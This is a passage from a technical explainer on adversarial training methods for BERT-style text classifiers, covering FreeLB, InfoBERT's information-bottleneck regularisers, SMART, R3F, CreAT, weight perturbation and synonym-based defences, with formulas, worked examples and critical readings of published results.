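The theorem also requires the transformed inputs to be farther apart than the margin by which the classifier separates the classes. Otherwise the classifier would treat them alike anyway, and invariance would add nothing. Sokolić and colleagues give the example of a circle, which looks the same after a quarter turn, so a classifier gains nothing from learning to ignore the rotation. FreeLB's perturbations are deliberately small and lie along one short path, so it is doubtful that they meet this condition. Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem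 compares upper bounds on the error, not the errors themselves.

A simpler objection is that invariance at K different radii does not amount to K separate requirements, since a model that withstands every perturbation within ε also withstands the smaller ones. If PGD found the worst perturbation within ε and the model learned to resist it, training at smaller radii would add nothing. FreeLB can gain from the smaller radii only because real training falls short of this ideal. PGD trains on one imperfect estimate of the worst case, which does not ensure that the model also resists smaller perturbations.

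Experiments on graphs give this more modest explanation some support. In *Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs* (2020), Kong, Wu and colleagues, including two of FreeLB's developers, applied the same accumulation of gradients to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, perturbing each node's numerical features. They found that PGD's perturbations were nearly all of one size, while their method trained on a much wider range of sizes. On a graph of products, ordinary training reached 79.45% accuracy, FreeAT 79.42%, PGD 80.96% and their method 81.76%. When they cut the number of training epochs so that their method took about as long as ordinary training (91 minutes against 88), it still reached 80.64%.

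Kong and colleagues attribute the accumulated version's lead over PGD to its variety of perturbation sizes, and FreeAT's weaker results to outdated perturbations. On two other datasets the accumulated version again came first, PGD second and FreeAT third, but the gap between the accumulated version and PGD was smaller than the variation between runs. The comparison also changed several things at once. PGD and FreeAT used eight ascent steps, while the accumulated version used three and had no projection, so only those three steps limited how large its perturbations could grow.

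## What does InfoBERT add to the training objective?

InfoBERT adds two regularisers to the training loss without changing how perturbations are chosen, which is where PGD and FreeLB differ. One limits how much information the embeddings carry about individual words. The other increases the information shared between the vector that summarises a sentence and the words that are moderately sensitive to perturbation. *InfoBERT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) adds both regularisers either to ordinary fine-tuning or to FreeLB. Its tables use the name InfoBERT for both versions, so a comparison with FreeLB may show the regularisers used instead of FreeLB or added to it.

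### Mutual information and the information bottleneck

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For two quantities X and Y it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

with the sum running over all pairs of values. If X and Y are independent, p(x, y) equals p(x) p(y), so every logarithm is zero. Logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, so that the label holds one bit of uncertainty. A feature that always agrees with the label shares one bit with it, and a feature that agrees 90% of the time shares 0.53 bits.

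Naftali Tishby and two colleagues introduced the information bottleneck in 1999. It is a criterion for a good internal representation T of an input X when the task is to predict a label Y:

maximise I(Y; T) − β I(X; T)

The first term rewards a representation T that predicts the label. The second penalises the information T retains about the input, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Compressing the representation is meant to improve robustness by removing incidental details that an attacker could exploit.

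Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) use a toy problem in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* to show how a bottleneck could improve robustness and how it can fall short in practice. The input has two numbers. The first lies between −10 and 10, and its sign always matches the label. The second lies between −1 and 1, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. An ideal bottleneck would keep one bit, the sign of the first number, which usually takes a big change to flip. The bottleneck classifier they trained also relied on the second number, and shifting that number by 1 was enough to fool it. They could not tell whether the fault lay in the training procedure, the approximate objective or something else.

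### From the bottleneck to distances between embeddings

In InfoBERT, T is the set of vectors output by the embedding layer, one per token, and the rest of the network acts as the classifier. Lowering the usual classification loss raises a lower bound on I(Y; T), the first term of the bottleneck, so this term requires no change to ordinary fine-tuning.

The second term is harder. A text of 128 tokens in the larger BERT has 128 × 1,024 = 131,072 numbers in T, far too many for a reliable estimate of I(X; T). Wang and colleagues therefore replace it with a sum over single tokens, using a chain of inequalities:

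I(X; T) ≤ Σᵢ I(X; Tᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ Σⱼ I(Xⱼ; Tᵢ) ≤ n Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; Tᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens. Adding up the tokens' separate contributions counts any overlap more than once, which gives the first inequality. The last holds because the model computes Tᵢ from Xᵢ alone, so no other word can share more information with it. Since the sum is at least as large as I(X; T), subtracting it gives a lower bound on the bottleneck objective:

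I(Y; T) − nβ Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; Tᵢ)

The factor n is unnecessary. If Tᵢ depends only on Xᵢ, the other words give no further information about Tᵢ once Xᵢ is known, so I(X; Tᵢ) equals I(Xᵢ; Tᵢ) and the bound holds without n. The extra factor makes no practical difference, because tuning β absorbs it and the working formula omits it.

Each remaining term still needs an estimate. The method uses an upper bound that compares matched and mismatched pairs:

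I(Xᵢ; Tᵢ) ≤ E[log p(t | x)] over matched pairs − E[log p(t | x)] over random pairs

The bound is large when a vector is much more probable under its own token than under a random one. Wang and colleagues then treat p(t | x) as a Gaussian distribution centred on the token's embedding, with a fixed variance. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance from the centre. The constants cancel, leaving the penalty

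β Σₖ [ −c ‖t′ₖ − tₖ‖² + average over j of c ‖tⱼ − tₖ‖² ]

where c is a positive number set by the variance. The sample t′ₖ may be the embedding tₖ with random noise, an adversarially perturbed version of it, or tₖ itself. If it is tₖ itself, the first part vanishes and only the average squared distance between embeddings remains. Training then pulls the embeddings closer together. (The published formula sums j up to the number of examples but divides by the number of tokens, so it is unclear whether the comparison covers one text or the whole batch.)

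In the two-token example from the first section, the embeddings (0.5, 0.2) and (−0.1, 0.4) are 0.63 apart. Moving each a tenth of the way to their midpoint gives (0.47, 0.21) and (−0.07, 0.39), which are 0.57 apart. Their sum is unchanged, so the score stays at 1.6, but replacing the first token with the second now lowers the score by 0.18 instead of 0.20. Across a whole vocabulary, smaller distances between word embeddings should make each substitution less disruptive, provided the layers above do not compensate.

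Later layers can compensate for smaller embeddings. If every embedding shrank by half and the next layer doubled its weights, the penalty would fall to a quarter while every prediction stayed the same. Miyato and colleagues normalised embeddings to close the reverse loophole, in which the model enlarges them. Combining the penalty with FreeLB makes shrinking the embeddings less useful, because a perturbation of fixed radius would be larger relative to them.

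The Gaussian assumption also changes what the regulariser does. A real embedding layer adds no noise, so as long as no two tokens share an embedding, each vector identifies its token perfectly. I(Xᵢ; Tᵢ) then equals the full uncertainty about the token, and moving the embeddings closer together does not lower it. With noise, nearby embeddings are harder to tell apart, so moving them closer does lower it. The regulariser therefore reduces the information that would remain after adding noise to the embeddings, which is more like smoothing than compression.

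Wang and colleagues also tried learning p(t | x) with an extra neural network. They trained BERT on SNLI and MNLI with only the bottleneck regulariser and tested it on ANLI, an entailment dataset that people wrote to fool models. Accuracy rose from 26.5% to 27.1% with the extra network and to 27.7% with the fixed Gaussian. On MNLI, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 83.1% with the extra network and to 85.9% with the Gaussian. Wang and colleagues suspect that the extra network was hard to train.

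A further test compared applying the penalty to single words with applying it to the sentence vector. When RoBERTa was trained on SNLI and MNLI, the two versions scored almost the same on ANLI, with 33.9% for words and 33.8% for the sentence vector, while plain RoBERTa scored 33.2%. When the training data also included ANLI and another entailment set, the word version scored 56.2%, the sentence version 55.1% and plain RoBERTa 53.7%.

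### Anchoring the sentence vector to some of the words

The anchored feature regulariser acts on the sentence vector Z, the last layer's output for the special token at the start of the text. Its purpose is to make Z depend more on words that are informative but hard to exploit. For each training text, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's embedding, without moving the embeddings.
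2. Rank the words by the norm of their gradients.
3. Set aside the words with the smallest norms, which are often punctuation or function words and carry little information. Also set aside those with the largest norms, which an attacker could exploit most easily.
4. Reward mutual information between Z and the embeddings of the remaining words, called anchored features.

The gradient is the one that PGD would use for its first step from δ = 0. InfoBERT skips the step itself because it needs only the ranking. The full objective is

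maximise I(Y; T) − nβ Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; Tᵢ) + α Σⱼ I(Tⱼ; Z)

where the last sum covers only the anchored words. The α here is a weight and has nothing to do with the step size α in PGD and FreeLB.

Wang and colleagues suggest, as an example, keeping the words ranked between 50% and 80%, counting from the least sensitive. In a ten-word text, this band keeps three words and drops the five least sensitive and the two most sensitive. Their entailment experiments used 50% to 90%, which would also keep the second most sensitive word. For question answering they used 75% to 95%.

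In one example from the InfoBERT paper, the premise describes two women sitting near some poker chips and playing cards, and the hypothesis is that two women are playing poker. The anchored words include "Two", "playing" and the words for cards and poker, which a reader would compare. In another example, the premise describes people hanging upside down on a roller coaster, and the hypothesis is that they are on a ride at an amusement park. The anchored words include "people", "flipped" and "roller" in the premise, and "ride" and "park" in the hypothesis.

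To estimate the mutual information, InfoBERT uses InfoNCE, a method that turns the estimate into a task of telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. A small network with a hidden layer of 300 units gives a score s(t, Z) to a word embedding t paired with the sentence vector. For each anchored word the estimate is

s(t, Z) − log Σ e^(s(t′, Z))

with the sum running over discarded words t′. Take the ten-word text with four anchored and six discarded words. If every score is 0, the estimate is −log 6, or −1.79. If the anchored word's score rises to 2, the estimate rises to 0.21. Training can achieve this by changing the scoring network, the embeddings or the sentence vector, until Z resembles a summary of the anchored words more than of the others.

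InfoNCE gives a lower bound on mutual information when the non-matching examples are drawn at random from all features. InfoBERT instead draws them from the words that Z is meant to rely on less. The resulting objective is a reasonable training signal, but its value is no longer a reliable estimate of mutual information.

Wang and colleagues checked their selection of anchored words by training a model with and without adversarial examples in the data. On adversarial test texts, the added examples increased the mutual information between word vectors and the sentence vector, and the increase was larger for anchored words than for discarded ones. This is consistent with robust models relying on anchored words, but it does not establish that this reliance causes the robustness.

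The rule for discarding the most sensitive words can also discard the word that decides the answer. If a hypothesis contains "not", for example, a good model should respond strongly when that word changes. The gradient norm can be large both for such words and for words that expose a weakness in the model, which may be why the experiments dropped only the top tenth of the words instead of the top fifth.

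### What the robustness theorem covers

Wang and colleagues support the bottleneck regulariser with a theorem about adversarial texts. They call a text adversarial if a person would still give it the original label, the model gets it wrong, and no word's embedding has moved by more than ε. They justify this per-word limit by pointing out that most word-substitution attacks choose replacements close to the original in an embedding space. However, TextFooler measures closeness with vectors made for finding synonyms, and two words that are close there may be far apart in BERT's embedding space.

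Writing X′ and T′ for the attacked text and its embeddings, the theorem bounds the gap |I(Y; T) − I(Y; T′)|. This gap stands in for the difference between performance on clean and on attacked text. The upper bound is

B₀ + Σᵢ [ B₁ |𝒯|^(1/2) I(Xᵢ; Tᵢ)^(1/2) + B₂ |𝒯|^(3/4) I(Xᵢ; Tᵢ)^(1/4) ]

plus two matching terms for the attacked words, with constants B₃ and B₄. The symbol |𝒯| is the number of different values the features can take, which the theorem assumes to be finite. Wang and colleagues conclude that reducing the information in each embedding narrows the gap, and that adversarial training helps further by reducing the information in attacked words.

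The bound can be too large to constrain the gap. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, but the proof gives B₀ as log C, where C is the largest number of adversarial versions that any text has. With three labels, the gap cannot exceed log 3, so once a single text has three adversarial versions, B₀ alone allows the largest possible gap, even if all the information terms are zero. An eight-word hypothesis with 50 candidates per word has up to 50⁸ versions, or about 39 trillion.

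The other constants contain the factor B = 4√(2 log 2) / min p(x), where min p(x) is the probability of the rarest text. If the 570,000 pairs in SNLI were equally likely, B would be about 2.7 million. The proof also has a sign error. It multiplies B by log(1/B), which is negative because B is always greater than 4, but later steps treat the product as positive. Dropping the affected terms, those with B₁ and B₃, repairs the proof, but the fourth-root terms remain and still grow with the information.

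A more important problem is that the theorem assumes the embedding layer adds no noise, and under that assumption the distance penalty does not lower I(Xᵢ; Tᵢ). The theorem suggests a direction for training but guarantees nothing about a trained model, so the evidence for InfoBERT has to come from experiments.

Experiments on images give some reason for caution about using an information bottleneck as a defence. Earlier work had found that classifiers with a bottleneck could withstand attacks better than adversarially trained ones. Korshunova and colleagues repeated such tests with stronger attacks. On MNIST, they reduced a bottleneck model's accuracy to zero by restarting a 40-step PGD attack from enough random points. On CIFAR-10, their best bottleneck model kept 15.8% accuracy under a combination of strong attacks, compared with 0% for models without a defence, but results for bottleneck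 models varied widely between training runs.

Korshunova and colleagues attribute the earlier successes largely to gradient obfuscation, in which the loss surface around an input becomes so flat or irregular that gradient-based attacks miss nearby adversarial examples. TextFooler and similar programs use no gradients, so this effect would not hide a text model's weaknesses from them in the same way, but it could still weaken FreeLB's search for perturbations during training. Korshunova and colleagues tested bottlenecks without adversarial training and name combining the two as a promising direction, which is what InfoBERT does when added to FreeLB.

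Bottlenecks may also help text models with problems other than attacks. *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (Mahabadi, 2021) reports better generalisation on 13 of 15 entailment datasets that differed from the training data. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) continues the work on attacks, using film reviews and news.

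### Settings and training time

The best settings differed between tasks, as the values that Wang and colleagues used for the larger BERT and RoBERTa models show.

| Setting | Entailment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck weight β | 0.05 for RoBERTa, 0.001 for BERT | 0.00005 |
| Anchored feature weight α | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Band of anchored words | 50% to 90% | 75% to 95% |
| Epochs | 3 | 2 |
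| Batch size | 256 | 32 |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00003 |
| Maximum length in tokens | 128 | 384 |

The InfoBERT experiments that added FreeLB used three ascent steps, a step size of 0.1 or 0.04, and a perturbation radius of 0.3 or 0.2. The random starting perturbation had a norm of 0.1 or 0.

The weight β is a thousand times smaller for question answering than for entailment with RoBERTa. Wang and colleagues think this is because a model that must mark the exact words of an answer needs more detail about each word. As they increased β from a very low value, scores on both ordinary and adversarial questions rose, but beyond 0.00005 the score on ordinary questions began to fall. Anyone applying InfoBERT to another task, such as classifying IMDB reviews or AG News items, therefore has to tune β again.

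InfoBERT without FreeLB took between a third and a half less training time than FreeLB and still scored higher on ANLI. The saving is plausible because FreeLB makes three full passes per batch, while InfoBERT needs one backward pass to rank the words and another to update the model, and the two can share a forward pass. Adding the regularisers to FreeLB does not save this time, since the three ascent steps remain.

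### How much does each regulariser contribute?

Wang and colleagues also trained BERT with each regulariser separately, using only SNLI and MNLI as training data. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | ANLI | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 26.5 | 86.7 | 91.3 |
| With bottleneck only | 27.7 | 85.9 | 91.7 |
| With anchored features only | 28.0 | 86.6 | 91.9 |
| With both | 29.2 | 85.9 | 91.6 |
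| FreeLB | 27.7 | 86.7 | 92.3 |
| FreeLB with bottleneck only | 29.3 | 87.0 | 92.3 |
| FreeLB with anchored features only | 30.3 | 86.9 | 92.3 |
| FreeLB with both | 30.9 | 87.2 | 92.2 |

Each regulariser improves the ANLI score on its own, and using both improves it more. In ordinary fine-tuning, the bottleneck adds 1.2 points, the anchored features add 1.5, and both together add exactly the sum, 2.7. With FreeLB, the gains partly overlap. The bottleneck adds 1.6 points, the anchored features add 2.6, and both together add 3.2. Adding the bottleneck to FreeLB with anchored features therefore gains 0.6 points, or about 19 of 3,200 examples, which is within the sampling error of about 0.8 points for a single score.

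All eight ANLI scores are also below chance. People wrote the first round's examples to fool a BERT model, so part of any gain may come from making different mistakes from that model. The ablation is therefore better evidence that the regularisers change BERT's predictions than that they make its reasoning more reliable.

The table's ANLI scores are not labelled as development or test scores, and they seem to be a mix of both. Judging by the paper's main results, the 26.5% for ordinary fine-tuning is a test score, while the 29.2% and 30.9% for the two full versions of InfoBERT are development scores. FreeLB's 27.7% matches neither its development score of 28.3% nor its test score of 27.4%. Using the development score as the baseline reduces the gain from adding both regularisers to FreeLB from 3.2 points to 2.6. The ablation also used a β of 0.05 for BERT with the bottleneck alone, fifty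 times the value listed for BERT's entailment runs.

There is a similar doubt about the results for models that also trained on ANLI. Wang and colleagues list plain RoBERTa at 53.7% on the development set and 49.7% on the test set, but Nie and colleagues had published 53.7% as a test score. If Nie and colleagues are right, InfoBERT without FreeLB leads plain RoBERTa on the test set by 2.7 points rather than 6.7.

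## What are the main variants of these methods?

PGD and FreeLB search a ball around a text's embeddings for a perturbation that raises the loss on the correct label. Other methods maximise a different quantity, use random noise instead of a search, perturb something other than the embeddings, or search a region of a different shape.

### Comparing outputs instead of using the label

Virtual adversarial training, the label-free method that Miyato and colleagues tried on film reviews, measures the change in the model's prediction with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions:

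KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [ p(y) / q(y) ]

with the sum running over the labels. The divergence is zero when p and q agree and grows as they move apart. Training adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(· | s) ‖ p(· | s + r) )

where s is the long vector of a text's joined embeddings. In the two-token example from the first section, PGD lowered the probability of the positive label from 83% to 76%, which gives a divergence of about 0.017.

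The search cannot start at r = 0, because the two predictions are identical there and the gradient is zero. Miyato and colleagues therefore compute the gradient at a small random offset d:

r = ε g / ‖g‖, where g is the gradient of KL( p(· | s) ‖ p(· | s + d) ) with respect to s + d

For a small perturbation r, the divergence grows with the square of r's length. A single step from a random start is enough to turn r towards the direction in which the divergence grows fastest.

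Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, applied a similar penalty to BERT and RoBERTa, to stop large models from overfitting small labelled datasets. Their objective is

F(θ) = L(θ) + λ · average over x of [ max over ‖x̃ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of KLs( f(x̃; θ), f(x; θ) ) ]

Here x̃ stands for the perturbed embeddings, and KLs is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. The symbol ∞ means the limit ε applies to each entry separately, as it does for pixels. SMART takes one ascent step, with ε = 0.00001 and a step size of 0.001. Because the step is a hundred times larger than the limit, projection cuts most entries back to +ε or −ε, which makes the result close to that of the fast gradient sign method.

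SMART also has a proximal step, which keeps each update from changing the model's predictions too much:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises F(θ) + μ · average over x of KLs( f(x; θ), f(x; θ̃(t)) )

θ̃ is a running average of earlier parameters, θ̃(t) = (1 − β) θ(t) + β θ̃(t−1), with β at 0.99 for the first tenth of training and 0.999 after that. The proximal penalty compares two models' predictions on the same input, unlike the smoothness penalty, which compares one model's predictions on two inputs. In practice, SMART makes one ordinary optimiser update per step instead of fully solving the minimisation.

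On MNLI, the full method raised BERT's accuracy from 84.5% to 85.6%. Without the proximal step it reached 85.4%, and without the smoothness penalty only 84.8%. On the much smaller RTE, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 71.2%, and either part alone gave at least 70.8%. The two parts therefore seem largely interchangeable on a small dataset, while the smoothness penalty accounts for most of the gain on a large one.

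Jiang and colleagues also grouped MNLI examples by how much five human annotators agreed on the label. SMART's lead over plain RoBERTa was larger on examples where the annotators disagreed. This fits SMART's design, since its penalty does not push the model towards a disputed label.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, extended the idea to pre-training with a method called ALUM:

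min over θ of E [ l(f(x; θ), y) + α max over δ of l(f(x + δ; θ), f(x; θ)) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second uses the model's own prediction on the clean input as the target. In pre-training, several words often fit a hidden position equally well, so the original word is a noisy label. Liu and colleagues found that a large weight on the second term helped pre-training, and they set this weight, α, to 10 in pre-training and 1 in fine-tuning.

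"Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models", which introduced ALUM, leaves out SMART's proximal step because it was slow. Instead, it trains BERT on Wikipedia in the ordinary way for 500,000 steps and adds the adversarial penalty for the next 500,000, which makes the proximal step largely unnecessary. With one ascent step, each adversarial update needs two more forward passes and one more backward pass than an ordinary update.

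To allow for the extra computation, Liu and colleagues also trained an ordinary BERT for 1.6 million steps, which took about as long. They then fine-tuned all the models without adversarial training.

| Pre-training | SQuAD 1.1 (question answering, F1) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI matched (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 million steps | 88.5 | 76.5 | 84.5 |
| Ordinary, 1.6 million steps | 89.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 |
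| ALUM, 1 million steps | 90.8 | 80.2 | 85.8 |

Longer ordinary training accounts for a third to a half of ALUM's apparent gain. Liu and colleagues also continued the pre-training of RoBERTa, which had already been trained on far more text. Further ordinary training did not improve it, but ALUM did.

### Is the gradient search necessary?

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, removed the search from SMART and put random noise in its place. Their method, R3F, minimises

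L(θ) + λ KLs( f(x), f(x + z) )

where each entry of z comes from a normal or uniform distribution of scale σ = 0.00001. R3F needs one extra forward pass and no ascent steps. If a backward pass costs as much as two forward passes, Aghajanyan and colleagues count 4 units per update for R3F, 3 for ordinary fine-tuning and at least 6 for SMART or FreeLB.

A second version, R4F, also divides each weight matrix of the classification layer by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector. The aim is to limit how far the encoder's representations drift during fine-tuning. But the layer can still shrink differences between representations, so a small change in its output does not guarantee a small change in the representation. R4F scored 90.1 on MNLI, compared with 91.1 for R3F.

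With RoBERTa-large, R3F equalled SMART's 91.1 on the MNLI development set. It scored 71.2 on CoLA, compared with 70.6 for SMART and 71.1 for FreeLB, and 97.0 on SST-2, compared with 96.9 for SMART and 96.7 for FreeLB. But on RTE it scored 88.5, well below SMART's 92.0. R3F's figures are the best of ten runs, while FreeLB's are medians of five, so the comparison with FreeLB is biased towards R3F.

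Aghajanyan and colleagues attribute the gains to less "representational collapse", the loss of generally useful features during fine-tuning. To test this, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2 with each method, froze it, and trained a linear classifier on its output for each of six other GLUE tasks. R3F or R4F did best on every task, ahead of SMART and ordinary fine-tuning.

These results suggest that a gradient search adds little to clean accuracy on most GLUE tasks when the perturbation is as small as SMART's. For a text of 43 tokens with 768 numbers each, SMART's limit of 0.00001 per number restricts the whole perturbation to a length of about 0.0018. The FreeLB runs in the InfoBERT experiments used radii of 0.2 and 0.3, which are more than a hundred times larger.

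It is unclear whether the perturbation matters at SMART's scale. In the two-token example, PGD's perturbation of length 0.15 gives a symmetric divergence of 0.036, but one of length 0.0018 gives only about 0.000005. A transformer may be more sensitive than this toy model, but a random direction also has far less effect than the gradient direction. The gain may also come from dropout, which R3F used at a rate of 0.1. If the clean and noisy passes draw different dropout masks, their outputs differ even without noise, and the penalty works much like the one in R-AT, which compares predictions under two masks.

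The search helps when perturbations are larger. Miyato and colleagues ran a comparison on IMDB closely similar to the R3F one, using the same label-free penalty with and without a search. Random noise on labelled and unlabelled reviews lowered the error from 7.39% to 6.78%, about 40% of the reduction from virtual adversarial training. On DBpedia, a task of sorting Wikipedia pages into 14 categories, the error was 0.90% at baseline, 0.85% with noise and 0.76% with virtual adversarial training.

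In *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern with BERT on MNLI, using a radius of 0.1. Accuracy was 84.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, 84.1% with random noise and 85.2% with a gradient search. Aghajanyan and colleagues did not test their models under attack, so R3F's results don't show that noise could replace the search as a defence.

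Another low-compute alternative to FreeLB penalizes differences between a model's predictions for two wordings of the same text. In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, this penalty is the KL divergence between the predictions for a simple argument and for a more complex rewording of it. It tied with FreeLB at 57.53, though the FreeLB version also had a squared-error penalty. Both versions were 99.47% accurate at judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises, some of which were irrelevant.

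The tie is only weak evidence that the two methods are equivalent. The accuracies in this part of the competition are all multiples of about 0.53 points, which implies that the test had about 190 questions and that each version got one wrong. The system without either method got two wrong. The ranking score exaggerates such differences because it divides accuracy by a penalty for bias, so one error lowered it from 100 to 57.53.

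### Disturbing the encoder as well as the classifier

A perturbation can raise the loss without changing much inside the encoder. The small classifier on top may be doing most of the failing. Wu and colleagues looked for this by recording two quantities early in training: the loss on the perturbed text, and the cosine similarity between the encoder's output vectors with and without the perturbation. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows.)

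On all four tasks tested, the perturbations from ordinary adversarial training raised the loss more than random noise did. On SST-2 and MNLI, they also changed the encoder's output strongly, and accuracy rose by 1.2 and 0.9 points respectively. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, they changed the output no more than random noise did, and accuracy fell by 3.4 points.

Their method, CreAT, therefore searches for a perturbation that does both:

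δ* = argmax over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ L(f(x + δ), y) − τ cos( h(x), h(x + δ) ) ]

Here h is the encoder's final output, and τ is the weight given to changing h in the search. With τ = 0, the search is ordinary PGD. Training then minimises the average of the clean loss and the loss at x + δ*. The table shows accuracy for BERT on MNLI, on DREAM (questions about dialogues) and on AlphaNLI (choosing the more plausible explanation of an event).

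| Training | MNLI | DREAM | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.3 | 63.0 | 65.2 |
| Random noise | 84.1 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Search for higher loss only | 85.2 | 64.0 | 64.9 |
| Search for changed encoder output only | 83.5 | 65.0 | 65.7 |
| CreAT, both | 85.3 | 66.4 | 67.1 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training helps only when it disturbs the encoder's representation. The results for DREAM and AlphaNLI support this, but those for MNLI do not. On MNLI, searching only for perturbations that disturb the representation lowered accuracy below that of ordinary fine-tuning, and adding this objective to the usual search gained only 0.1 points.

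CreAT adds its perturbation to the embeddings, whereas some training methods for generative models perturb hidden layers directly. In a 12-layer BERT, CreAT and PGD changed the lower layers about equally, but CreAT changed layers 10 to 12 more.

This difference matters most in pre-training, because fine-tuning keeps the encoder and discards the layer that predicted the hidden words. Wu and colleagues continued BERT's pre-training with each method and then fine-tuned it on HellaSWAG. The model scored 42.6 without adversarial training, 42.7 with FreeLB, 43.1 with PGD and 43.8 with CreAT.

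*Improved Text Classification via Contrastive Adversarial Training* (Pan, Hang and colleagues, 2021) also works on the representation, but it changes the training loss instead of the search, adding a contrastive loss that trains the model to give a text and its perturbed version similar representations. It also perturbs the model's embedding matrix, which holds one vector per vocabulary entry, so every occurrence of a word shifts in the same way, whereas PGD can move two occurrences in different directions. Across several GLUE tasks, the method raised the average score of BERT-large by 1.7% and RoBERTa-large by 1.3%. On three datasets for recognising a user's intent, RoBERTa-large trained this way on half the data performed about as well as it did with ordinary fine-tuning on all of it.

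### Perturbing the weights

Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Weight Perturbation as Defense against Adversarial Word Substitutions*, perturb the model's weights as well as the embeddings. If a small change in the weights greatly raises the loss, the model sits in a narrow valley of the loss surface, and such solutions tend to do worse on new data. Their method, MAWP, extends FreeLB. In each ascent step it does the following:

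1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights w at the current perturbed embeddings x + δ.
2. Move the weights a small distance uphill: w ← w + η ‖w‖ ∇w L / ‖∇w L‖, with η = 0.00001.
3. Compute the gradients again at the new weights. Add the weight gradient to the running average, as in FreeLB, and use the embedding gradient for an ordinary PGD step.

After K steps, MAWP restores the original weights and updates them with the averaged gradient. It also subtracts a term built from the uphill moves of this minibatch and earlier ones. When these moves keep pointing in the same direction, the extra term takes the model further downhill, which is meant to speed up training. Each ascent step needs two full passes, so MAWP takes about twice as much compute as FreeLB with the same K.

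Xu and colleagues also combined FreeLB with an existing weight perturbation method from image research. Comparing this combination with MAWP helps isolate the effect of MAWP's accumulated term. On SST-2 under TextFooler, accuracy was 14.8% for the combination and 31.3% for MAWP. On AG News, the figures were 32.0% and 31.4%, so the accumulated term did not help there.

### Limits for each token

PGD and FreeLB apply one radius to the whole text, so a longer text leaves less of it for each token. If the tokens share a radius of 0.3 equally, each one moves by 0.046 in a 43-token news item but by only 0.020 in a 215-token review.

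A limit per token replaces the single condition ‖δ‖ ≤ ε with one condition for every token i:

‖δᵢ‖ ≤ εᵢ

TAVAT (token-aware virtual adversarial training), which Linyang Li and Xipeng Qiu introduced in 2020, limits the perturbation of each token separately. The limit for a token therefore does not shrink as the text gets longer, and a large perturbation of one sensitive word does not reduce how much the others can be perturbed.

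TAVAT limits each token's perturbation separately, which is closer to a word-substitution attack than a shared limit would be, since replacing one word does not limit how far the attacker can move the next. But the attack moves a few words a long way and leaves the rest unchanged, while TAVAT lets every word move a short way. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, TAVAT's accuracy under attack was within 2.5 points of FreeLB's in all six tests, so the change made little difference there.

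### Regions built from synonyms

A ball contains shifts in every direction, most of which lead to no word. DNE and ASCC instead build the region from the words that an attacker might use. As Xu and colleagues describe it, both methods take the embeddings of a word and its synonyms and form their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all. The perturbed embedding of word i is a weighted average

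xᵢ + δᵢ = Σ aⱼ e(sⱼ), with every aⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ aⱼ = 1

where the sⱼ are the word itself and its synonyms, and e(sⱼ) are their embeddings.

Suppose the first token in the two-token example, at (0.5, 0.2), has one synonym at (0.2, 0.1). The hull is the straight line between them. Moving along it to the synonym lowers the score from 1.6 to 1.1. The synonym is 0.32 away, more than twice PGD's radius of 0.15, so PGD would never train on it. When the score is linear, the worst point in a hull is always at a corner, which is a real word, but in a transformer it can lie between words.

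ASCC trains the model to withstand the worst point in the hull (Yoo and Qi, 2021, *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*). DNE also averages the model's predictions over many randomly altered copies of the text. The benchmark by Li and colleagues used 100 copies for AG News.

If training found the worst case, the model would withstand every substitution on the list. But gradient search is not guaranteed to find the worst case, and the attacker may use a different list. Li and colleagues tested the effect of a different list on AG News by training models with each method, once using the attacker's own synonyms and once using synonyms from GloVe, a standard set of word vectors.

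| Method | Synonyms used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler | Accuracy under TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNE | The attacker's | 93.4 | 44.9 | 42.2 |
| DNE | GloVe | 93.9 | 28.7 | 28.2 |
| ASCC | The attacker's | 91.4 | 39.0 | 44.2 |
| ASCC | GloVe | 92.3 | 28.2 | 37.0 |

Under TextFooler, DNE lost 63% of its advantage over plain BERT's 19.1% when the attacker's synonym list was hidden from the defender, and ASCC lost 54%. Yet the defender's list was quite similar to the attacker's. About 70% of the words in the defender's list also appeared in the attacker's vocabulary, and for those words the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms.

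The methods evidently protect well against the substitutions used in training and much less well against others. Li and colleagues argue that a defender cannot know an attacker's synonyms, and that researchers should report results obtained without them. In that setting, FreeLB, which uses no synonym list, kept 31.6% accuracy under TextFooler, slightly more than either method.

### Training on real substitutions

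Yoo and Qi's method, A2T (short for "Attacking to Training"), leaves the embeddings alone and trains on altered texts made of real words. Its objective is

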